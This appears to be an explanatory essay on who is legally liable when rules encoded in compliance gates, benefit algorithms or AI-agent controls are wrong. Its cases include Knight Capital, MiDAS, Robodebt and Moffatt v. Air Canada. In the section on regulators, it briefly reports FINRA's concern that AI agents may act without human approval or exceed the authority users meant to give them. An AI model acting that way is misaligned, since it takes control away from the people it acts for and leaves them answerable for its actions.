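Computer security teams have also automated compliance, and some of their tools work much like a gate for agents. When an engineer proposes a change to a company's cloud systems, a policy engine such as Open Policy Agent can evaluate the proposed settings and block the change before it takes effect. A hospital might use a rule like this:

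```
DENY change IF storage.label == "patient data"
            AND storage.public_access
```

This catches a common and serious mistake, but a change can pass the check and still leave the hospital in breach of privacy law. The storage might be closed to the public but open to all 3,000 employees, when the minimum-necessary standard would allow only 40 of them access. An engineer might have forgotten to label the storage, so the rule never applied. Or an administrator might have changed the setting directly in the cloud provider's control panel, bypassing the policy engine. Better code would fix only the first of these failures, which is in the encoding. The second is in the data, and the third is in the coverage of the check.

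Other projects automate the handling of compliance evidence rather than the compliance decision itself. NIST's OSCAL is a set of formats for recording security requirements, how a system meets them and what an assessor found, so that different software tools can exchange the information. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has an initiative called 20x that relies more on machine-readable evidence and less on long written documents.

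Structured evidence is easier to search, compare and update than a long document, but it doesn't settle what a requirement means. A correctly formatted file can record that a company reviews access rights every month, even if the manager responsible approves the whole list without reading it. Software can confirm that the review took place on time. An assessor could test whether it worked by checking whether people who left the company lost their access at the next review.

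## Who answers to the regulator when an encoded rule is wrong?

The regulated organisation usually answers to the regulator, even if a supplier wrote the rule and an AI agent made the decision. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that AI agents have no legal personality in most jurisdictions. They can't owe duties or be sued, so a person or company has to be responsible for what they do. Health, data-protection and financial law differ in how they assign that responsibility and in how far they excuse an honest mistake.

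### Hospitals and their contractors

Suppose the hospital's gate lets the billing agent read a patient's whole procedure history when the claim needs records from only one visit. HIPAA requires the hospital to limit that access, so HHS can penalise the hospital. Contractors have the same duty, so HHS can also penalise an outside firm that runs the billing agent.

Section 160.402(c) of the HIPAA regulation also makes a hospital liable for violations by its agents, including staff and contractors, when they act within the scope of that role. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or firm that acts on somebody else's behalf and under their control. A language model is not an agent in this sense, and the hospital answers for it as it would for any other software it uses. When HHS issued the current version of the rule in 2013, it explained that whether a contractor counts as an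 agent depends mainly on whether the hospital has the right to control how the contractor does the work, for example by giving instructions along the way.

A hospital that dictates the rules in its contractor's gate and corrects them every week will probably end up with better rules. But that control also makes it more likely that the contractor is legally the hospital's agent, and that the hospital is liable for the contractor's violations. Leaving the rules to the contractor is still a poor defence, because the hospital remains liable for its own failures and would know less about what the gate releases.

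### Controllers and processors

The GDPR places the main responsibility on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The controller must comply and be able to demonstrate that it does. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions and has fewer duties. If a processor decides the purposes itself, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use of the data.

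A supplier's default settings can make this division unclear. Under the EDPB's guidance, a processor may choose technical details such as the software, but only the controller may make the essential decisions, including which data to use and how long to keep them. Suppose a supplier delivers its gate with a preset retention period of seven years, and nobody at the broker changes it. The broker is still responsible for keeping Claire's data that long. If the supplier only sold the software and never handled the data, it is normally neither a controller nor a processor, so the regulator may be able to pursue only the broker.

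### Executives who sign

Financial law also makes named people responsible. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they are responsible for internal controls, have evaluated them, and have told the auditors about significant weaknesses. A payment gate that lets one employee complete every step could make part of that statement wrong. The Act's criminal penalties apply to executives who certify a report knowing that it falls short, so an unnoticed encoding error would not be a crime. But if management finds that the error is a material weakness, it cannot report that the company's controls are effective.

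The UK's senior managers regime assigns each main area of a financial firm's business to a named manager. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can act against the manager personally, but it has to show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. A manager who commissioned independent tests of a gate's rules and had the errors corrected would have a good defence, even if one error got through. Approving the gate without asking who had checked its rules would be hard to defend.

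### What regulators have said about AI agents

Regulators have so far applied these existing duties to agents rather than writing new ones. FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers, covered agents in its 2026 oversight report. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert later repeated the report's list of risks. Agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how an outcome came about. Ruppert adds that agents lack human employees' tacit knowledge and may be less predictable than ordinary supervision assumes.

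The most important part of the note for liability is its disclaimer. Under it, the note creates no new requirements and does not reinterpret existing ones, and FINRA's rules, which are meant to be technology-neutral, continue to apply to brokers. Ruppert also reports that brokers are beginning to explore agents that execute trades, which would fall under the SEC's rule on automated orders.

The UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Its paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) states that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish organisational responsibility for legal compliance". It also warns that errors that cascade through several agents can make it harder to establish who was responsible, and recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for human approval. The paper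 describes itself as a basis for discussion, not policy.

The regulators took a more formal step on 30 October, when they published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for consumers (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026). In November they wrote jointly to ministers, setting out what they expect of firms bringing such products to market (DRCF, 2026).

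The FCA published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* on 24 November 2026. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress. For a bank that checks an agent's actions against encoded rules, that would include knowing what those rules permit.

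The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use agents. A bank has to work out whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, and it should weigh the liabilities it takes on by accepting an agent's payment instructions. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator's advice to consumers describes two ways of giving an agent authority. The customer can approve each transaction or let the agent act within preset limits. Those limits are also encoded rules, so a bank that applies a customer's daily limit to each payment separately may have to explain why it accepted later payments that took the day's total over the limit. O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA followed up with examples of good and poor practice and again stressed that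 agents need clear limits.

The FCA can regulate some suppliers too. Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company whose agent moves money or arranges loans may need FCA authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. A supplier that only sells rule-checking software probably does neither, in which case the bank would still be the only firm the FCA supervises.

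The data-protection regulator, the ICO, takes the same view of responsibility. It has warned that companies must protect personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). But the ICO also recognises gaps, and has opened a six-week call for evidence to inform guidance and a statutory code on agents (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). Neely adds that the ICO has only made enquiries about recent incidents with agents and has not found anyone in breach. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission holds that companies are liable under consumer-protection law for what their autonomous agents do, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan).

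These statements make it very hard for a firm to blame its agent or its supplier. They are less helpful to a firm that read an ambiguous rule carefully, encoded one reasonable interpretation and later learned that the regulator preferred another. The best guide to how a regulator treats faulty automation is a case much older than AI agents.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large US broker, used software called a router to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. The router split each large order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange introduced a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had updated its router to take part.

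According to the SEC's findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers in Knight's order router but missed the eighth, which still contained a function Knight had stopped using years before. The new orders carried a marker that switched this old function on. It no longer received the count of shares already traded, so it kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than four million trades in 45 minutes.

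Staff suspected the new code and made the problem worse by removing it from the seven servers where it worked, because those servers then began to run the old function too. According to the passage of the order that Courthouse News quotes, by the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million and brought the firm close to bankruptcy.

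Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges that concerned its controls more than the programming mistake itself. The SEC (2013) said that Knight had lacked adequate safeguards to limit the risks of its market access and had not adequately reviewed whether its controls worked. The case was the first under the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010.

One missing safeguard was an automatic stop. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that Knight's tool for displaying risk was not linked to order entry, so exceeding a limit did not stop any orders. Most of the unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit. A limit on a screen works only if somebody is watching and knows what to do, and the people watching at Knight did not yet understand what had gone wrong.

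Before the market opened, the firm's systems also sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and named the old function. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts and staff did not usually read them, but the SEC counted them as a missed opportunity to find the error. A hospital that sends its gate's rule errors to a mailbox nobody reads would create the same kind of evidence against itself.

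The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight lost on the trades, so a broker has a strong reason to prevent such errors whatever the regulator does. A hospital that releases too much patient information may lose very little itself because the harm falls on the patients, so the regulator's penalty has to provide more of the incentive.

### A gate that the law requires

Rule 15c3-5 is unusual because it directly requires something like a gate. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls that check orders before they reach the market. In simplified form, the financial checks look like this:

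```
REJECT order IF exposure + order.value > capital_limit
             OR order.price OR order.size is outside set limits
             OR order looks like a duplicate
```

The first check needs a running total, as a cap on total refunds does. Knight's orders were individually small, and the problem was visible only in the total. The rule also requires brokers to block orders that would violate any regulation that applies before an order is entered, and to restrict the use of trading systems to people they have approved.

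These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for some customers that are brokers themselves. The broker can buy the software from an independent supplier, but it must set and change the limits itself. Before the rule, some brokers let large customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, and relied on the customers' own checks. For an agent that trades, the requirement means that neither the customer nor the agent's developer can have the power to loosen the controls. Letting a supplier update the rules on a broker's system without asking would also be hard to reconcile with the requirement.

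The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* lists a breach of the certification duty among the charges against Knight. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had processes for establishing controls, not that the controls met the rule. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to check the wording of their certificates and to have controls that halt a system when it malfunctions.

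Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR requires a gate in such detail. A hospital can still take most of the gate's design from the rule by putting the check on the only route to the data, connecting the limits to an automatic stop, deciding who may change them, and testing them regularly.

### The encoding as evidence

When something goes wrong, the encoded rule and its log become evidence of what the organisation understood and did. Their value depends on what the law asks about fault:

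| Law | Question about fault | Useful evidence from the gate |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA penalties | Did the organisation know of the violation, or would it have known with reasonable diligence? | Test results, alerts and the date of the first complaint |
| GDPR fines | Was the infringement intentional or negligent? | The reasons for the chosen reading, and who approved it |
| UK senior managers regime | Did the manager take reasonable steps? | The reports that the manager asked for and acted on |
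| Rule 15c3-5 | Were the controls reasonably designed, and did the firm review them? | The limits, the routes they cover and the review records |

A careful encoding can support a defence to all four. It records exactly which rule was in force on a given day, and few organisations could produce a similar record of their staff's habits. If the hospital also kept its privacy officer's test cases and a note of why it rejected other readings, it can show that it took the question seriously. Under HIPAA, HHS cannot impose a penalty for a violation that did not involve wilful neglect if the organisation corrects it within 30 days. An engineer can correct one rule in an afternoon, but retraining 200 clerks could take months.

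But the 30 days start when the organisation knew, or should have known, of the violation. If the hospital's own log shows that a tester reported the over-broad billing rule in March and nobody acted until a patient complained in September, the hospital has probably lost this defence. A comment in the code can be just as damaging. The Cedar rule that capped medical queries at 50 results had a comment calling the number a heuristic, which a regulator could take as an admission that nobody had based it on what the task needed.

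A wrong rule in a gate can also affect more people than a clerk's mistake, because the gate repeats the error every time it applies the rule. A clerk who misreads the policy might open 20 records too widely in a day, and a colleague might read it correctly. A gate that releases too much on 200 patients each working day will have done so for about 50,000 by the end of the year. HIPAA caps the total penalty per year for identical violations, but under the GDPR the number of people affected is a factor in deciding whether to fine and how much.

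The same log can limit the damage, because it shows exactly which patients the error affected. Without the log, a hospital might have to assume that it affected every patient in the database.

An organisation would be making a mistake under the GDPR if it tried to protect itself by not writing down its reasons. The GDPR requires the controller to demonstrate compliance, and a regulator is unlikely to believe that an organisation deliberated carefully if it kept no record of doing so. The greater danger is a file that contains a lawyer's warning that an interpretation was doubtful but no sign that anyone responded.

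Refusals can bring penalties too. HHS has taken action against dozens of healthcare providers that did not give patients their own records on time. A hospital whose gate blocks every unusual request can't defend those refusals by showing that it never disclosed too much.

### If the regulator wrote the code

Suppose HHS published an official Cedar rule for billing, a hospital used it unchanged, and the rule turned out to allow more than the regulation does. Current law would give the hospital less protection than one might expect, even though penalising it would seem unfair.

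The closest existing example is automated tax advice. *Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2020) examines the Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool from the US tax authority that asks people questions and tells them how the law applies. It found that such tools present complicated or unsettled law as simple, and that their answers sometimes differ from the law. A taxpayer who follows a wrong answer still owes the correct tax, and the answer is a weak defence against penalties because it isn't among the authorities that tax law recognises for that purpose. Reasonable reliance on a professional adviser's opinion can excuse a taxpayer from penalties, so people who can't afford an adviser, who are the most likely to depend on the free tool, have the least protection when it is wrong.

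In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government insurer's local representative had accepted a farm's replanted wheat for coverage, although a published regulation excluded it. When drought destroyed the crop, the US Supreme Court held that the insurer did not have to pay, because an official's mistake cannot change what the regulation says. By the same principle, an error in official code probably would not change the regulation either.

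An organisation that only wants to avoid punishment has a better argument than one seeking money, because regulators are reluctant to penalise people for following their published advice. The FCA goes further than most regulators, with a handbook policy of not acting against a firm for behaviour that the FCA considers in line with its guidance at the time. The policy also covers guidance from industry bodies that the FCA has confirmed. If the FCA confirmed a shared encoding like ISDA's, firms could gain some protection without Parliament enacting any code. But the FCA would still judge whether a firm's behaviour was in line with the guidance, and its policy does not bind a court hearing a customer's claim.

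A government could remove the doubt by giving official code the force of law. Everyone who ran it on the same facts would get the same lawful answer, and small organisations could comply without paying for their own interpretation. The body that made an error would also bear the consequences, which would give it a stronger reason to test its code.

One of the fullest arguments against giving code the same status as the law it represents comes from New Zealand, where the Better Rules programme began. In *Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (2021), Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes argue that such code is an interpretation of the law. Like Hildebrandt, they want the courts to keep the final say on what the law means. They still support publishing the code, as long as users can see that it is one reading and can dispute it.

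Enacting code as law would also cause practical problems. Few legislators could read the code they were voting on. If the text and the code disagreed, somebody would have to decide which prevailed, and the faulty vote-counting specification in New South Wales shows that such disagreements can affect real outcomes. If the code prevailed, each bug would be law until the legislature met to repeal it.

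A limited safe harbour would avoid most of these problems. The text would remain the law, but the regulator would promise not to penalise anyone who correctly ran the current version of the official code, until it withdrew that version. This would give hospitals and banks a reason to use the code and report its errors. The protection would have to depend on honest use, so that a hospital couldn't keep exploiting an error it had noticed. Hospitals would still bear a large share of the risk, because the official code can define an open claim but can't ensure that a hospital's claims system records one correctly.

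## Who compensates people harmed by an encoding error?

When a regulator penalises an organisation, the victim usually receives nothing. A patient or customer who wants compensation has to bring a separate claim, and the organisation may then try to recover the money from its software supplier. In the best-known cases, which all concern government benefits, the state paid most of the compensation and suppliers paid little or nothing.

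### One blocked record and the claims that could follow

Suppose a hospital's policy lets any doctor on duty in the emergency department see a patient's allergies. The hospital buys a gate, and the supplier's engineer encodes the policy to allow only doctors already assigned to the patient. When an agent preparing a summary for the emergency doctor requests the allergy list, the gate blocks the request, so the summary omits the patient's penicillin allergy. The doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient spends a month in intensive care.

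The patient's most obvious claim is against the hospital, for negligence. The patient has to show that the hospital failed to take reasonable care, for example by not testing the rule on an emergency admission, and that this failure caused the injury. The hospital could reply that the doctor should have asked about allergies, but that doesn't help much if it employs the doctor, because an employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work.

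The patient can't sue under HIPAA, which only the authorities can enforce, but some state courts accept its rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires. In Europe, if an error breaches the GDPR, Article 82 lets people claim compensation from a controller or processor for financial loss or distress. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that claimants must show that the breach harmed them, but that the harm does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

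The hospital could then sue the supplier for breach of contract. The patient has no contract with the supplier, so would have to prove negligence or use product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of fault. Either could also try to sue the engineer, or the privacy officer who approved the rule, but this is seldom worthwhile because few employees could pay for a month in intensive care and the employer is usually liable anyway.

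A retention rule that deletes records too early may also destroy the evidence a claimant needs. If the broker had deleted Claire's agreement in 2023, she might have struggled to prove that it overcharged her.

### Arkansas: lost hours of home care

In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people should receive. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyer. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that the supplier had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. The claimants' side discovered these errors only during a lawsuit.

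Other bad results may have come from the algorithm's design rather than its code. The algorithm cut one amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems", according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence*. The state might have caught such cases by first running the algorithm on existing patients, but Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be.

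In May 2018, a state judge banned the algorithm because the state had adopted it without adequate public notice, not because of the coding mistake, the Associated Press (2018) reported. A federal case led to better explanations for people whose hours the state cut, and the claimants' lawyers recovered fees. As reported, neither case compensated people for the care they had lost, and there is no report that the supplier paid anything.

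One obstacle is that US states are immune from most claims for money. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) describes a later case in which the plaintiffs avoided this obstacle by suing officials personally. Officials' immunity doesn't cover violations of clearly established constitutional rights, and an appeals court let the case proceed. It settled for $460,000, but the fault was different: officials had cut three people's care while their appeals were pending, under the system that replaced the 2016 algorithm.

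Brant Fries, who designs assessment systems of this kind, blamed the way Arkansas introduced the system. According to the University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Fries recommends phasing in changes and letting people adjust the results, and says Arkansas officials ignored this advice. A hospital that removes human discretion from a supplier's gate could face the same criticism in court.

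### Michigan: false findings of fraud

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud, and until August 2015 MiDAS could decide cases without human review. Bridge Michigan explains that one of its rules, "income spreading", treated occasional earnings as if the person had earned them across a whole quarter. Suppose a worker earned $3,900 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Spreading assigns $300 to every week, so the worker appears to have hidden income in the nine weeks when they earned nothing.

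MiDAS also produced a finding of fraud if someone did not return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The system flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. An initial state review found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

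Michigan eventually paid $20 million in a settlement that a court approved in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Most of the people affected got none of it. The agency initially estimated that MiDAS affected at least 40,000 people, but the state's supreme court limited the case to those who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that this left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims.

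A separate lawsuit concerned whether the contractors were also liable. FAST Enterprises had built MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions had advised the agency and helped manage the project. In 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss the claims against either firm before trial (*Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*).

FAST argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. The judge held that this defence protects those who rely on the law as it stood, and Michigan law already required the agency's representatives to examine claims. FAST had also promised that its system would comply with state and federal law. When FAST argued that MiDAS was not a "person" under the relevant statute, the judge replied with a line from an earlier appeal: "MiDAS did not create itself." CSG had recommended income spreading when neither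 the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures, and had helped write the specification that required automatic decisions.

This ruling meant only that a jury could find the firms responsible, and no jury ever considered the question. The case ended in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). The four remaining claimants settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, and both firms maintained that they would have won. The Sixth Circuit had already granted two agency supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that the notices and appeals the four claimants received were inadequate.

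The claim against the contractors also relied on a civil-rights statute that covers people who act with a state's authority. A patient of a private hospital would usually need another basis for suing the hospital's supplier.

### Robodebt: an unlawful policy, faithfully automated

Australia's Robodebt scheme used similar averaging from July 2015 to November 2019. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how the government spread the income in people's tax records evenly over a period and compared the result with the fortnightly income they had reported. Anyone who could not explain a difference received a debt notice. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

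The averaging method worked as the government intended, but social security law based benefits on actual fortnightly income. Government lawyers had raised this problem in late 2014, before the scheme began, and a tribunal later rejected averaging in many cases.

The first settlement, in 2021, was for A$112 million. A royal commission then made thousands of documents public, and claimants used them to allege that senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026, the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

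Most people from whom the government collected money on an averaged debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without giving evidence of harm. They can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric injury. If a debt notice helped to cause someone's death, relatives who developed a psychiatric illness as a result can also claim. But people receive nothing if they replied to a notice with their real income and the government then calculated their debt from that.

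The new claim accused five senior officials of misfeasance in public office. This requires proof that an official knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers and knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, the likely harm. The claim settled before trial, so the court never decided whether the officials were liable. The government is paying the whole settlement.

### Coding mistakes and unlawful policies

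Of these three cases, only Arkansas included a clear coding mistake. MiDAS and Robodebt mostly enforced rules that officials had approved, so both were encoding errors when compared with the statute but not with the agency's policy. Colorado's benefits system had many more coding mistakes than Arkansas. In the mid-2000s, its programmers entered over 900 incorrect rules, some of which denied Medicaid to pregnant women, according to the University of Michigan page.

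This difference affects who is likely to pay. A supplier that misread the hospital's allergy policy has failed to deliver what the hospital ordered. If the policy itself had said "assigned doctors only", the supplier could argue that it built what the hospital asked for. The Michigan ruling suggests that this argument may fail if the supplier recommended the rule or promised legal compliance.

Engineers usually test code against the policy they were given, which can't show whether the policy itself is lawful. Robodebt would have passed such a test. Somebody also has to compare the policy with the law, and have the authority to stop the project if the two conflict.

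### Taxpayers who blame their software

In US courts, many taxpayers have blamed tax software for mistakes, usually with little success. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court upheld a penalty and remarked that tax software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it". In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), by contrast, the court waived the penalty for a single data-entry mistake, made in an unfamiliar version of a program, because the taxpayer had made a genuine effort to get the return right.

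Even then, the taxpayer owed the tax. These cases mostly concern what people typed in, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat a proven fault in the program. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, promises to pay penalties and interest that result from the program's calculation errors, but not the additional tax. A similar guarantee for a gate would help a hospital if the software counted days wrongly, but probably not if the hospital had chosen the wrong reading of "assigned".

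### What the supplier's contract usually decides

When an organisation sues its supplier, the contract often matters more than who made the mistake. Three kinds of term are common in business software contracts.

A liability cap limits what the supplier has to pay, often to the fees from the previous 12 months. If the hospital pays $200,000 a year for its gate and owes the injured patient $3 million, it could recover at most $200,000 from the supplier under such a cap. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, and the hospital and supplier may argue about whether compensation to a patient counts as an indirect loss.

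A supplier's disclaimer might make the hospital, as the customer, responsible for checking that the rules comply with the law. The hospital would then have no claim for a misreading it failed to notice. FAST's contract did almost the opposite, and the judge used the promises in it against FAST.

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. Suppliers often indemnify customers against claims that the software infringes a copyright or patent, but are less willing to cover losses from a customer's failure to comply with the regulations that apply to it. Some contracts require the customer to indemnify the supplier for claims arising from the customer's data or settings. Under such a contract, a hospital that edits one rule could have to pay the supplier's legal costs as well as its own if the edit leads to a claim.

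Courts don't always enforce contract terms that limit a supplier's liability. In *St Albans v ICL*, an English case from the 1990s, a supplier's software overstated the number of people liable for a local tax, so the council set the tax too low. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance, and awarded about £1.3 million. The Court of Appeal reduced the damages but upheld the decision on the cap. English law also forbids businesses to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. US courts are generally more willing to enforce a cap between two businesses, with exceptions such as fraud.

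Many disputes never reach a court because the customer still needs the system. ArcaMax carried a report on Colorado, where Deloitte ran the state's benefits system under a contract now worth $354.4 million. After an audit found errors in 67% of the notices it sampled, the state and the company entered "heated" negotiations.

### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products first sold or used after 8 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including cloud software and AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

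Courts can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. They must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules could help a patient who has no access to the gate's code or log.

Only people can claim for their own losses, although their heirs, or an insurer that has paid them, can take over a claim. The directive covers three types of damage:

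- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody used for professional purposes

If the allergy case happened in Germany, the patient's injury would be of the first type. A customer whose broker deleted an agreement too early would probably have no claim, because the agreement was part of the broker's professional records. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) add that purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not create liability by themselves. Regulatory fines and most business losses are excluded because they are financial losses and the organisation is not a natural person. People can still claim for privacy harm under the GDPR.

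The hospital may be a manufacturer too, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that wrote its own gate, or substantially modified a supplier's, could be liable without fault. If both hospital and supplier are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and no contract between the two can reduce what the patient can claim. The hospital and supplier settle their shares largely under national law, except that customers of small software firms can agree in advance not to recover the compensation from them.

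A supplier escapes liability if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. This would protect the supplier of a gate that correctly enforced a harmful law, but not one whose gate enforced a misreading of the law. A supplier that can still update its gate cannot defend itself by arguing that the gate worked on the day of sale if a later update caused the defect.

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in other claims about AI under national law. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. A family that loses money because an encoded rule wrongly refuses a benefit therefore still depends on national law, which differs between member states.

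### When a language model wrote the rule

Now suppose the hospital used a language model to write the allergy rule, and its privacy officer approved the code. The hospital could not avoid liability by blaming the model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal held the airline liable after its website chatbot misdescribed the refund policy for bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only about C$650, and the decision does not bind other courts. But it fits the ordinary principle that an organisation is responsible for the tools it uses.

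It is less clear what counts as a careful approval, and no reported judgment has set a standard for approving model-written access rules. A court could ask whether the officer could read the code, how long the review took, and whether anyone tested requests that the gate should allow. Models are known to drop conditions when they translate rules, and human reviewers often miss errors, as did most of the law students who were ready to certify a Catala program. A signature from someone who couldn't read the code might therefore count against the hospital, as evidence that it knew a check was needed but didn't arrange a real one.

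The hospital would also find it hard to recover the money from the model's provider. Providers commonly disclaim accuracy in their terms and tell customers to check the output, and the mistake may have come from the hospital's own prompt. Under the EU directive, the model is a product because it is software, and a model that made decisions inside the gate could be a component of the gate. A model that only wrote the rule beforehand looks more like a tool the hospital used to build the gate. Courts have not yet decided whether the provider of such a model would be liable for the resulting injury.

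It is also uncertain whether the rule itself counts as a product. The directive's recitals exclude information and "the mere source code of software" from the definition. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A rule already running in a gate is probably part of the software. A set of rules that a hospital downloads and installs itself might be treated more like the newspaper, and that classification would determine whether the author of the rules could be liable.

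### Should the deployer, the vendor or the approver bear the loss?

The best argument for making the deployer pay is that the deployer decides where to use the rule and can test it on its own data. Only the hospital knows how quickly its staff assign doctors to emergency patients. The patient also knows which hospital treated them, but may never learn who supplied the gate. But a small clinic may have no way to inspect the software, and one serious claim could ruin it if its insurance doesn't cover the error.

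A vendor can correct a mistake for all its customers at once. If 200 hospitals use the same faulty rule, having the vendor test it properly costs less than having each hospital do so. But a vendor liable for every failure would also pay for wrong labels and late updates in hospital databases it doesn't control. It might respond by raising prices or, if it expects more claims over disclosures than over refusals, by writing rules that refuse anything doubtful.

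Making approvers personally liable would give them a strong reason to read carefully. It would also encourage them to refuse every unusual rule, and victims would rarely recover their full losses. An employee who must approve 50 model-written rules in a morning has little control over the quality of the review. Personal liability makes more sense for someone who knew a rule was wrong and approved it anyway, as claimants alleged the Robodebt officials did.

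A sensible arrangement would let the injured person recover everything from the deployer, which could then recover from the vendor the share caused by the vendor's mistakes. The deployer would pay for harm caused by its own policy and data, and the approver would pay only for deliberate or reckless conduct. Low contractual caps on the vendor's liability now prevent this, because they leave the deployer to pay most of the compensation even when the vendor alone made the mistake. A hospital with enough bargaining power can ask for a higher cap on injuries caused by the vendor's rules, and for proof that the vendor has insurance to cover it.
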